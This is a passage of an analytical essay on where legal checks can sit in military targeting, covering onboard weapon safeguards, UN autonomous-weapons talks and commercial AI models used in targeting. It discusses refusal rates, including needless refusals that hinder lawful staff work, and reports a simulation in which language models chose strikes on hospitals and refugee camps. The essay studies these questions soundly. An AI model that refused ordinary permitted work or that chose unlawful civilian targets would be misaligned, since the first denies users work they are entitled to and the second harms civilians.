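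Congress has mostly tried to strengthen the role of the person who gives approval. The Senate's draft defence bill, as Just Security described it in July, would require that commanders and operators can supervise the system, stop it and understand the context in which it is working, and that they are trained to question its output. But Just Security criticises the proposals behind the bill for not establishing how much time, information and independence a person needs for their review to count as a safeguard. A commander who could stop the system but had only four seconds to review its output would still meet much of the wording.

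Meanwhile, the Pentagon has cut the staff who might use that time. Just Security reports that resources for preventing and investigating civilian harm have fallen drastically since early 2025, although the policies remain on paper. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the administration also wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence but needed Congress to repeal the law that requires it. In the same article, the retired general David Deptula argues that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful against an opponent like China. That may be true of procedures that need hours of drone video for each target, but it is a poor argument against employing people to keep the no-strike list up to date, which matters more when an air force attacks a thousand places in a day.

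The position of military lawyers has also weakened. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks. That September, the Pentagon authorised up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges, though far fewer went at first. Neither decision shows how many lawyers reviewed targets in Iran or how freely they spoke. But in most headquarters a legal adviser's only power is to object, and the dismissals give advisers a reason to object less often.

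## Checks at the weapon

The weapon, or the crew guiding it, usually gets the last view of the aim point before impact, so a check at this stage can account for changes since the commander approved the strike, but it leaves the least time to act on them. When the weapon reached the fuel depot at 09:20, about 120 people were within reach of the explosion, and the headquarters that had approved the strike at 04:00 could not see them. A camera on the weapon might have detected them.

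### The last seconds

Article 57's duty to cancel or suspend an attack was written for facts that come to light after the attack is planned. According to Sari, a 1973 commentary on the draft treaty explains that the people who launch an attack have separate duties from the planners because the planners' observations may prove partly wrong and circumstances may have changed since.

The duty has a practical effect only while a person or system can still stop the strike. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a proposal by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers for building the law into a targeting system, uses the term "execution moment" for the point at which a decision to use force becomes irreversible. For a sniper, that is the pull of the trigger. For a missile that its crew can steer in flight, it comes much later, perhaps a few seconds before impact.

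Those seconds involve an awkward trade-off. Suppose a glide bomb flies at 250 metres a second, and its camera has a field of view four degrees wide and 500 pixels across. To miss the aim point by a distance d with t seconds left, the bomb has to accelerate sideways at 2d/t². For a miss of 100 metres, the figures are roughly these:

| Distance to target | Time left | Width of view | Width of one pixel | Sideways acceleration needed |
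|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 12 s | 210 m | 42 cm | 0.14 g |
| 1,000 m | 4 s | 70 m | 14 cm | 1.3 g |
| 300 m | 1.2 s | 21 m | 4 cm | 14 g |

When the imaginary bomb is at 3,000 metres, a person is about one pixel wide in its image, so software could not tell a child from a fence post. At 300 metres a person is about a dozen pixels wide, but the bomb would have to swerve at 14 times the acceleration of gravity, which it probably could not do. Its view would also be so narrow by then that a crowd 50 metres from the aim point would be out of the picture but perhaps still within the blast. The bomb would therefore have to abort at around 1,000 metres, using a blurry image. A slow drone that can circle above the target has far more time.

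### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota in the courtyard of a family home. Analysts had followed the car for about eight hours and believed the driver was preparing another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

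The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before launch. The strike cell missed the child, and Said told reporters that a viewer would have had to be looking for one. CNN later reported that the CIA had warned that civilians were probably present, possibly including children in the car, but the missile was already in the air and hit seconds later.

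Crews can sometimes steer a laser-guided missile away by moving the laser spot to empty ground, but they need enough warning. Suppose a missile takes 30 seconds to arrive and a warning takes 20 seconds to reach the crew, who then need 5 seconds to decide and 10 to steer the missile somewhere safe. The warning is 5 seconds too late. In a crowded neighbourhood, there may be no safe place to steer it. The best argument for putting a check on the missile is that software there would avoid the 20-second delay.

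It is less clear that such a check would have saved the family. The strike cell already had live video and two minutes to hold fire, but nobody in it was assigned to look for civilians. Said blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, found no violation of the law, and recommended measures to make strike cells challenge their own assumptions. Software that looked for people might have detected the child, but it would not have corrected the belief that the car contained a bomb, which came from misreading a day of innocent errands.

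### Limits set before launch

The simplest onboard checks need only a clock and a reliable position. They do not have to recognise anything, so engineers can test them thoroughly. Before launch, the operator loads a boundary and a time limit, and the weapon attacks nothing outside that boundary or after that time. The operator can also load no-strike zones, such as a circle around each hospital. If jamming makes the position unreliable, the weapon should enlarge the no-strike zones or break off the attack.

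The zones are only as accurate and current as the list they were copied from. A weapon loaded at dawn has no record of a clinic that opened at noon, and a zone around a listed hospital does not protect people walking down a road. The weapon's response when a limit applies also matters. A circling drone can fly home, but a falling bomb will still land, so planners need to choose a safe impact point in advance.

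Limits on area and time also reduce what the operator has to foresee. A weapon that searches a 20-by-20-kilometre box for two and a half hours covers 400 × 2.5 = 1,000 square-kilometre hours, and a farmer could drive into any part of the box at any time. A weapon that searches a 2-by-2-kilometre box for 15 minutes covers 4 × 0.25 = 1 square-kilometre hour.

The US Air Force tested a more elaborate version in a programme called Golden Horde, in which bombs communicate with one another after release and can change targets. The Air Force said that the bombs choose only from preset "plays", attack only targets on an approved list and cannot break rules of engagement that a mission planner has loaded. It also said that the system does not use machine learning to decide what to strike.

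In the first flight test, in December 2020, an F-16 dropped two of these bombs. They established contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer, but the preset rules ranked other targets higher, and the bombs identified the top two. They did not fly to those targets because somebody had loaded the wrong software, and the new guidance commands did not reach the navigation system. Both bombs hit a fail-safe location that planners had chosen in advance. The Air Force reported better results from later flights in 2021.

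The fail-safe location worked, but the connection between the part that chose targets and the part that steered was broken. If the default on a real mission had been the original target, the same fault could have blocked a command to abort, and the bombs would have continued to that target. An onboard check therefore needs to be tested along the whole path from the sensor to the steering fins. The December test also provides little evidence about legality, because its preset rules ranked military targets on a test range and did not have to account for civilians.

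### From a governor to a complete legal model

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a much more ambitious check called the "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It blocks the attack unless the robot's orders call for force and no rule from the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbids it. If an attack passes, the governor searches for the combination of weapon, aim and release point that would achieve the attack's purpose with the least harm to civilians.

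In one simulation, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, where its rules forbid an attack, so the governor withholds fire. This works because the simulation correctly identifies the place as a cemetery. If the drone's software labelled it a field instead, the governor could still allow the attack while applying its rules perfectly. Its default is sensible, though, because the robot can fire only if it has a positive reason to and no rule forbids it.

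Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz argue for a much more limited check, which they call minimally-just AI. A person still decides whether a target is lawful, and the weapon only looks for things it must not hit, such as a red cross, a person surrendering or a civilian who has come into view. If it finds one, it breaks off the attack. This is attractive because engineers could add the check to an ordinary guided missile without giving the missile any new power to choose targets.

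A check that can only stop an attack fails more safely than one that can approve it. If it fails to detect a red cross, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the check. However, crews may take less care if they expect the missile to catch their mistakes, and an enemy may misuse protected signs to shield its vehicles, which is unlawful but happens. Some false alarms are probably acceptable if a crew can look again and retry, but they do more harm when the target is about to fire on a town.

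Kwik and colleagues go furthest in the other direction by putting every legal test into one hypothetical system. It generates possible attacks, predicts their results and scores each one for military advantage (MA) and incidental harm to civilians (IH). It then applies three formulas:

- **Choice of target:** if two targets offer about the same MA, choose the one with the lower IH.
- **Proportionality:** allow an attack only if IH ÷ MA is no greater than a threshold, p.
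- **Minimisation:** choose the option with the lowest IH ÷ MA.

Other filters remove attacks that would break a weapons treaty or fall short of the commander's goals. Only attacks that pass every filter remain, and the system ranks them by military advantage. It keeps applying the filters until the moment of attack, and must cancel the attack if an assumption about the target, its value or the expected harm no longer holds.

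The minimisation formula shows how turning a legal rule into arithmetic can change what the rule requires. Suppose one attack has an advantage of 10 and an expected harm of 1, for a ratio of 0.10, and another has an advantage of 100 and an expected harm of 8, for a ratio of 0.08. The formula selects the second attack, which has eight times the expected harm. Kwik and colleagues use a ratio because the law lets commanders reject a precaution that would sacrifice too much advantage. But "minimise civilian harm" and "minimise harm per unit of advantage" are different instructions, and an engineer would need a lawyer to say when each applies.

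A larger problem is that investigators may be unable to find out why an outcome received its scores. Kwik and colleagues suggest that people label example outcomes with numbers for values such as military advantage and civilian life, and that a machine-learning model learn from those labels to score new outcomes. They keep the legal tests explicit so that an investigator can see which one an attack passed or failed, but the numbers used in those tests may come from a neural network that nobody can fully explain. An investigator could confirm that 0.08 was below the threshold without learning why the network scored the harm as 8.

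Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that this is a sketch. They do not say how to build the modules or whether building them is feasible. They accept that telling combatants from civilians may remain very difficult, though they expect that software will soon be able to tell military aircraft from civilian ones. They also allow several machines or people to share the tests, as long as every test takes account of everyone involved. A smart missile, for example, might run only the proportionality calculation. It would still need a current figure for military advantage from elsewhere, because its own camera could not show that the armoured brigade had already crossed the river at another point.

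### Two weapons that find their own targets

When a weapon chooses its own target, its onboard software does part of the required verification, even if nobody designed it as a legal check. Sari applies the four parts of verification to two examples modelled on real Israeli weapons.

The Harpy is a drone that destroys air-defence radars by diving into them. The operator sends it to an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, compares each radar signal with a stored library of hostile systems, and attacks when it finds a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy aborts.

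The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that can recognise targets with a camera and deep learning. The pilot normally chooses a target type and assigns each bomb a particular target. The manufacturer lets the user's rules determine whether a bomb may attack something else if it can't find its assigned target, and has said that the bomb might in future select a second target automatically. Sari imagines a similar weapon that would search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, rank the ones it finds and divide the attack among them.

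| Part of verification | Harpy | SPICE-250 type, with wider freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Operator collects signals for the library; weapon listens for radars | Operator prepares target profiles; weapon searches with its camera |
| Judging reliability | Operator sets the required match; weapon measures it | The same, but using learned visual features |
| Legal characterisation | Operator, before launch | Operator, before launch, unless the weapon changes its own profiles |
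| Individuation | Weapon, immediately before it dives | Weapon, which must then keep track of the object until impact |

The Harpy does a fairly modest share of the work because the signal it detects defines the target category. A transmitter that matches the library is very probably a hostile radar, and the weapon attacks at once. The SPICE-250 type relies on visual proxies, so it could mistake a lorry with a gun-like outline for a gun. It also has to follow the right vehicle between detection and impact. Sari is most concerned about weapons that learn. If a weapon adjusts its own profiles or certainty threshold, it is no longer just applying the operator's legal characterisation and may be making a new one.

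Neither design, as described, accounts for people near the target. The Harpy aborts when it loses the radar signal it homes on, which has little to do with the law, since a silent radar is still a military objective. It would not abort if a family were camping beside a working radar.

### Three ways to handle proportionality

Nobody can finish judging proportionality until there is a specific target, so if the weapon picks its own target, a person or a machine has to finish that judgment after launch. The same is true of choosing, from several similar targets, the one whose attack would least endanger civilians. Sari sees three options for making these judgments.

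The weapon can **return the decision to a human** by sending its picture to an operator, who decides whether the attack should go ahead. This is the best legal option when it works, because the operator can know the commander's plan and weigh lives against military advantage. Sari notes that it would almost certainly slow the attack down. The weapon has to hold fire until it receives an answer, so this option suits a drone that can circle for an hour much better than a bomb with 12 seconds to fall.

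The weapon could judge proportionality itself by estimating the civilian harm and the military advantage and comparing them, much as Kwik and colleagues propose. This is fast and needs no contact with a headquarters. But Sari finds near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest targeting rules to apply, and that current AI cannot make the contextual value judgments it requires.

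**A weapon can be designed to disengage as soon as its software detects a possible risk to civilians.** It never has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so the designer has to solve a factual problem but not a moral one. However, the weapon becomes much less useful. Sari adds that avoiding civilian property is harder than avoiding civilians, because buildings, crops and parked cars are almost everywhere people fight.

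Disengaging is probably the most defensible choice for a weapon that cannot reach an operator, at least at sea, in a desert or against aircraft. It is a weaker safeguard in a town, because a camera cannot see people behind a wall. It could also give an enemy a reason to endanger more civilians, by keeping them beside its launchers for protection. At the fuel depot, though, 120 people were in the open at 09:20, and civilians in war are rarely easier to detect than that.

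### Who may make the judgment

It is disputed whether the law allows a machine to do any of this. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that only people may make the legal assessment. On this view, the operator has to make it before switching the weapon on, and it has to cover every strike that might follow, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active.

The ICRC therefore wants strict limits on where, for how long and against what an operator may use such weapons. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Its example is a civilian bus that soldiers briefly use and then return. An operator could approve the bus as a target in the morning, and the weapon could hit it that evening with ordinary passengers on board. The ICRC would also ban autonomous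 weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not seriously endanger civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers.

Sari replies that verification is not complete until something identifies the actual object, and a weapon that picks its own target makes that identification itself. On Sari's argument, anyone who insists that people must make every legal determination has to conclude that no autonomous weapon can be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not.

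Sari finds nothing in the verification rule that requires people to do the verifying. The treaty requires attackers to treat doubtful cases as civilian, for instance, and software can do this by holding fire whenever its confidence is too low. The machine must meet the standard that the law sets for people. If a person could feasibly verify the target with more certainty, the duty to do everything feasible generally requires using that person, unless the delay would sacrifice so much military advantage that the loss outweighs the added protection.

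William Boothby, a weapons law specialist whom Sari cites, similarly considers Article 57 neutral about whether a human or a machine takes the precautions. In his view, if a weapon decides what to attack and no person could ensure compliance in advance, the weapon itself must make the required determinations. But he has also written that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous attack decisions are unlikely to comply with the law except in unusual places with no civilians, and that an attacker should send a crewed mission if only a crew can verify the target.

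A defender of the ICRC could answer Sari by pointing to the Harpy. If an operator has good grounds to think that every matching signal in a small area over the next 15 minutes will come from a hostile radar, it seems a little artificial to say that the operator has not verified the target. The weapon only finds what the operator described. This argument works when the category is clear and the area is empty, but it weakens as the category becomes less clear or the area less empty. If a weapon is searching for guns near a village, the operator can foresee that civilians may appear but cannot know where they will be when the weapon hits.

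The ICRC's view leads to a design that relies mainly on limits set before launch, while Sari's requires a capable sensor, a way to abort or a way to return the decision to an operator after launch. A cautious force could adopt both sets of measures without settling the legal argument. The disagreement would matter more to a force that wanted to drop the limits because its software had become very good, since the ICRC would object however accurate the software was.

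### The UN text and the November conference

Governments have argued over the same issue in the Group of Governmental Experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's chair kept a "rolling text", a draft revised after each round of talks. The December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), came with a warning that no part had consensus until the whole text did.

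The version of 5 June 2026, which Sari analyses, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without its human operator intervening. It excludes weapons for which people determine the specific target or group of targets. Because a machine must perform all three functions to qualify, some delegations feared that a person merely clicking "approve" could take a system outside the definition. This would be easy to arrange in a kill web, where one component can propose the target, a person can confirm it in seconds and another component can strike.

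Several other paragraphs affect checks at the weapon:

- Paragraph 11 says that forces must use these weapons only in accordance with humanitarian law, including distinction, proportionality and precautions.
- Paragraph 12 calls for an appropriate level of human judgment and control but does not demand constant direct control.
- Paragraph 12A requires a responsible chain of command, including "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human".
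- Paragraph 15C says that the weapon's critical functions should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.
- Paragraph 18 says that responsibility cannot pass to machines.

Sari points out that paragraph 12A has two possible meanings. It may mean only that a person must answer for the legal assessment, in which case a machine could carry out parts of it, or it may mean that a person must make every legal assessment, which is close to the ICRC's position. The chair's commentary does not specify which. The text also does not list the tasks that a force may delegate, so a designer could not use it to decide whether a weapon should refer the judgment to a human, automate it or disengage.

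The text changed again before the group finished. Earlier versions restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC found that the July draft report dropped this restriction and asked states to restore it. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, which the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) called a positive signal at a time of deep division. However, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. At the same meeting, Russia said states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the words on control and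 human judgment set no new legal standard.

The review conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with this work. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a news report that nearly 100 countries had favoured negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed to a treaty mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states instead told the expert group to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028. They will not decide whether it should be binding until the drafting is finished.

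## Checks inside a general-purpose AI model used along the chain

The Geneva talks concern machines that select and strike targets, but a language model can influence a strike without doing either. The same model may summarise radio intercepts for an analyst, rank targets for a planner and draft a commander's orders. If its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, the refusals apply to all three users, and so does any mistake in the training. The model is therefore a fifth place for a legality check. It differs from the other four because a private company may control the check during the war.

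### Four layers of control

Developers build the first check into the model by rewarding it during training for declining some requests, and it keeps this trained refusal wherever it is deployed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) shows, for example, that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. A developer can also run classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers for forbidden content. A contract sets out how the customer may use the model. Finally, the armed force has its own controls, such as limits on who may use the model, which databases it can search and whether its output can go straight into a strike order.

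| Layer | Information available to it | What it usually lacks | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The request, the earlier conversation, any attached documents | Whether the documents are true and where the answer will go | Decline a request |
| Developer's classifiers | Traffic through the model, possibly from many users | Phone calls, other companies' software, the commander's plan | Block a request or alert staff |
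| Contract terms | Nothing, until a person notices a breach | Almost everything about a particular strike | Let the developer end the supply |
| Customer's controls | The user's role, the target record, the no-strike list, the orders | An outsider's view of whether the purpose is lawful | Block, hold or log any step |

The same request for a 200-word summary of a report on a walled compound could come from a planner preparing to attack the compound, a legal adviser arguing against the attack, or a relief officer sending food there. If the model refused, it would hinder the legal adviser as much as the planner, but if it complied, it might contribute to a strike that the text never mentions. Asking users to state their purpose helps a little, but the model usually cannot confirm the answer.

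Requests that are each harmless can also add up to something harmful. The customer can best deal with this, because its software can attach a target's record number to every request and show a reviewer everything staff have asked about that target.

A model's refusal works as a legality check only if the strike depends on the answer it refused to give. An analyst who is refused a summary can read the report instead, or use another company's model.

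### Claude's part in the war with Iran

Anthropic's model, Claude, was the first advanced commercial model on the Pentagon's classified networks. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which Anthropic's chief executive issued two days before the attack on Iran, lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. Claude sorted and analysed information in Maven Smart System, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a BBC story.

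Claude was almost certainly still running in Maven when the bombing started, because the Pentagon did not order its removal until 6 March. The day before, Amodei (2026) promised in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to keep supplying it so that troops would not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". His remark is hard to reconcile with Stanley's court filing about Grok's role in the strikes, unless Grok arrived later or Michael meant only some systems.

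None of these statements identifies a target that Claude proposed or an order that it drafted. Maven also draws on image recognition and ordinary databases, so its first-day target count does not measure Claude's influence.

Anthropic's limits did not cover this kind of work. Its weapons restriction covered weapons that take people "out of the loop entirely", and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. Even a much stricter model would have had little reason to refuse a request about the school in Minab, because the database listed it as a military site.

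### The dispute over permitted uses

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which quotes a later court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording.

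Amodei refused, and gave a different argument for each ban. He said fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but current models were "simply not reliable enough" to run them. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon answered that defence software must be available for every lawful purpose. The dispute was therefore over whether a supplier may forbid uses that the law allows.

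The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally applies to companies linked to foreign adversaries, and gave its staff 180 days to remove the company's products. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In late August a federal judge in California found "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent work that the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

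A legality check inside a commercial model is independent only if the developer can decide what the model refuses. Under this ruling, the government may treat that ability as a security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former officials supported the request. They argued that the Pentagon had not explained why it should have the surveillance capability, or how autonomous weapons fitted its commitment to follow international law, as Vincent (2026) reported in a later DefenseScoop article. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,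 judged a rehearing likely.

In September Michael said that Maven had moved from Claude to other models months earlier, and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude altogether by early October, about a month after the 180 days ran out. 정 attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. If a customer needs seven months to drop a model it no longer wants, a developer's threat to end a contract is unlikely to stop a particular strike.

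### OpenAI's agreement and the cloud argument

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day after Anthropic refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. The company runs its own classifiers and has security-cleared engineers working with the government. It also supplies its models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which "would require edge deployment".

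This argument is convincing for a weapon's last moments. A bomb with 12 seconds to fall, or a drone whose link the enemy has jammed, cannot rely on an answer from a distant data centre. But many weapons, such as the US drones controlled through Ramstein, have a working link and time to spare. A drone that can circle for an hour could in principle send images to a data centre and receive a target. The model's location does not prevent this, so if OpenAI's models never do it, the reason will be the contract, the classifiers or the engineers.

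A more common situation involves no autonomous weapon. Suppose a cloud model ranks 40 sites, summarises the evidence on the top ten and drafts the strike orders. A commander reads the orders for a minute and approves them, and a missile with no language model aboard hits the first site. The model had no contact with the missile, but it influenced which building was hit and who died there more than the missile's software did. This could plausibly happen because ChatGPT now runs on Maven, although Michael did not describe its tasks there.

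OpenAI could fairly reply that it never promised to stay out of targeting, since its promise concerns autonomous weapons. The published contract clause bars the system from "independently" directing such weapons wherever law, regulation or "Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control over a particular weapon, the clause does not apply. OpenAI says that later changes cannot loosen the contract because it refers to laws and policies as they exist today. In the published extract, however, the clause on human control has no date, and the only dated weapons policy is a 2023 directive on testing.

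Outsiders cannot resolve this because much of the contract is secret. In March Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe OpenAI's announcement that the contract excluded spy agencies such as the NSA. Carson is not neutral, since Anthropic helps fund the political group he co-founded.

### How often should a military model refuse?

A model for headquarters staff has to refuse less than a public chatbot does, because their job includes planning airstrikes, but how much less is a sensitive subject. Through a lawsuit, The Intercept obtained a contract document that describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as having "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI and the Pentagon now say the document was a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the phrase.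 Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, thinks the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". OpenAI's denial is consistent with its public statement that it does not supply models with "guardrails off". But the later contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, and the government has blacked out all of its text.

An overall refusal rate is a poor measure in any case, because it mixes needless refusals with justified ones. Suppose a headquarters sends a model 1,000 requests, 20 of which would help an unlawful attack, and the developer then retrains the model to refuse less:

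| | Lawful requests refused | Unlawful requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 98 of 980 | 16 of 20 | 11.4 per cent |
| After retraining | 10 of 980 | 4 of 20 | 1.4 per cent |

Staff would quickly notice 88 fewer pointless refusals but might never notice the model helping with 12 more unlawful attacks. A buyer should therefore set a maximum for the first column and a minimum for the second. The second is much harder to test because someone has to write realistic unlawful requests, and real ones may look like routine work.

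### A simulated war with three models

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested which targets models choose when nobody asks them outright to break the law. Six imaginary countries, all run by the same model, fought an air war over 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on five military targets, five dual-use targets (such as a bridge and a power facility) and five civilian targets (such as a hospital and a refugee camp). Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten in each of three regional settings.

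| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The civilian strikes break the rule of distinction. The dual-use strikes may be lawful, depending on the circumstances.

Six countries could each take up to three actions in each of 14 turns, for a maximum of 252 actions per simulation. If they used all of them, even LLaMA chose a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time. That rate still produced at least one violation in most of its simulations, and a model in a busy headquarters might handle far more than 252 requests.

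Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target a notional death toll based on past conflicts, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test of single questions would miss this trend. Drinkall argues more broadly that checking whether a model refuses plainly illegal requests is not enough.

These figures do not show how current models would behave. Newer models have superseded all three that were tested, Claude was not included, and nobody had adapted the models for military use. Half of the actions in the game were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and no human officers played it for comparison. Only the gap between LLaMA and Gemini in the number of civilian strikes was statistically clear. The method is still useful because a force could run it on the exact model it plans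 to deploy and repeat it after every update.

### Should a company have a veto?

The best argument for a developer's veto is that the developer is outside the chain of command. Hegseth could dismiss the Army's top lawyer but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a commander who is short of time cannot retrain the model.

But this independence has limits. Biddle reports that all four companies agreed to build prototypes for the armed forces and to exchange information with the Pentagon. A company that earns up to $200 million for helping to design a customer's tools, and that the customer can replace, is less independent than an outside inspector.

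A company also lacks the context to judge whether most strikes are proportionate, because it does not normally know the commander's plan or the danger to troops. If its model refuses to discuss an airstrike, the model may also refuse to look for hospitals near the target, which could put civilians at risk.

Checks inside the model also raise a question of authority, because voters can't remove a company's board as they can a government. The Intercept quotes Khlaaf's concern that private corporations are making determinations in war that are "ultimately state obligations". Amodei partly agrees, writing that operational decisions are the military's role and that no private company should be involved in them.

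These objections are strong against a company that rules on individual strikes but weaker against one that sets a few general limits, such as a ban on use in fully autonomous weapons. A company can set such limits without knowing about any operation, and the government can read them before it signs a contract. The limits last only as long as the government is willing to buy on those terms. A legislature could make them more durable by putting them into law, which would also give them the democratic authority that a company lacks.

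For individual strikes, a model is probably more useful for catching problems that human reviewers miss than for judging whether a strike is lawful. The force could use it to compare every draft order with the no-strike list and with analysts' unanswered objections. If it found a conflict, the command-and-control software would hold the order until an officer had dealt with the conflict, so the check would not depend on the model refusing anything.

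## Carrying legal conditions from one component to the next

A headquarters' hold on a strike protects people only if no weapon can attack while the hold lasts. In a kill web, the unit that finds a legal problem and the unit that fires may be hundreds of kilometres apart and use different software. The finding constrains the attack only if it reaches the weapon or its crew in a form they can apply, and if they cannot proceed without it. The unlinked note about the school in Minab apparently never reached either. A bare "approved" is easy to transmit, but whoever receives it does not know the reasons for the approval and so cannot notice when one of them stops being true.

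### The authorisation record

An authorisation record is data that accompanies an approved strike and lists the conditions the approval depends on. The table shows an example for the invented fuel depot, where a commander approved a strike at 04:00 and the weapon arrived at 09:20, twenty minutes after evacuees began walking past. Suppose also that a curfew keeps the road clear until 08:30.

| Field | Entry for the fuel depot | What a later component can do with it |
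|---|---|---|
| Target identity | Walled yard; coordinates of its corners; reference image | Compare the aim point with the approved place |
| Legal grounds | Military objective by use, because the army stores fuel there; losing the fuel would delay one unit by a day; no match on the no-strike list at 04:00 | Reopen the decision if the army leaves or the delay stops mattering |
| Sources and dates | Drone images from 03:30 on Tuesday; database entry reviewed last week | Reject the record if a source is too old |
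| Assumptions | Trucks still in the yard; road beside it empty | Look again, or hold the strike if a report contradicts one |
| Permitted area and weapon | Inside the walls; one named type of warhead | Refuse a different aim point or a larger warhead |
| Greatest expected civilian harm | Close to zero deaths; back to the commander if the estimate reaches one | Stop when a new estimate exceeds the limit |
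| Expiry | Impact no later than 08:30 on Tuesday | Refuse to attack after that time |
| Approved by | The commander, by name, with the legal adviser's advice | Confirm the authority and know whom to ask |
| Revocation | Commander or duty officer, by radio, until one minute before impact | Break off when a genuine cancellation arrives |

Most components need only part of this record. The weapon needs the coordinates, the image, the limits and a way to receive a cancellation, while the details of the sources can stay at headquarters. Headquarters would sign the record digitally, using software that computes a code from the contents and a secret key. The weapon can test the code without knowing the key, and the test fails if anybody changes even one digit of the coordinates. A signature proves who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are correct.

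The expiry time comes from the assumption likely to fail first. The yard may remain a depot for months, but planners can count on an empty road only until the curfew ends at 08:30. The whole record therefore lapses then, and the weapon due at 09:20 cannot attack. Planners would probably have discovered this at 04:00, because they already knew the arrival time and their software could have compared it with the expiry time. They would then have needed a faster weapon or a new estimate for 09:20, and anyone making that estimate would have had a reason to ask who uses the road in the morning. The limit has to apply to impact rather than launch, because a slow drone launched at 08:25 could still arrive at 09:20.

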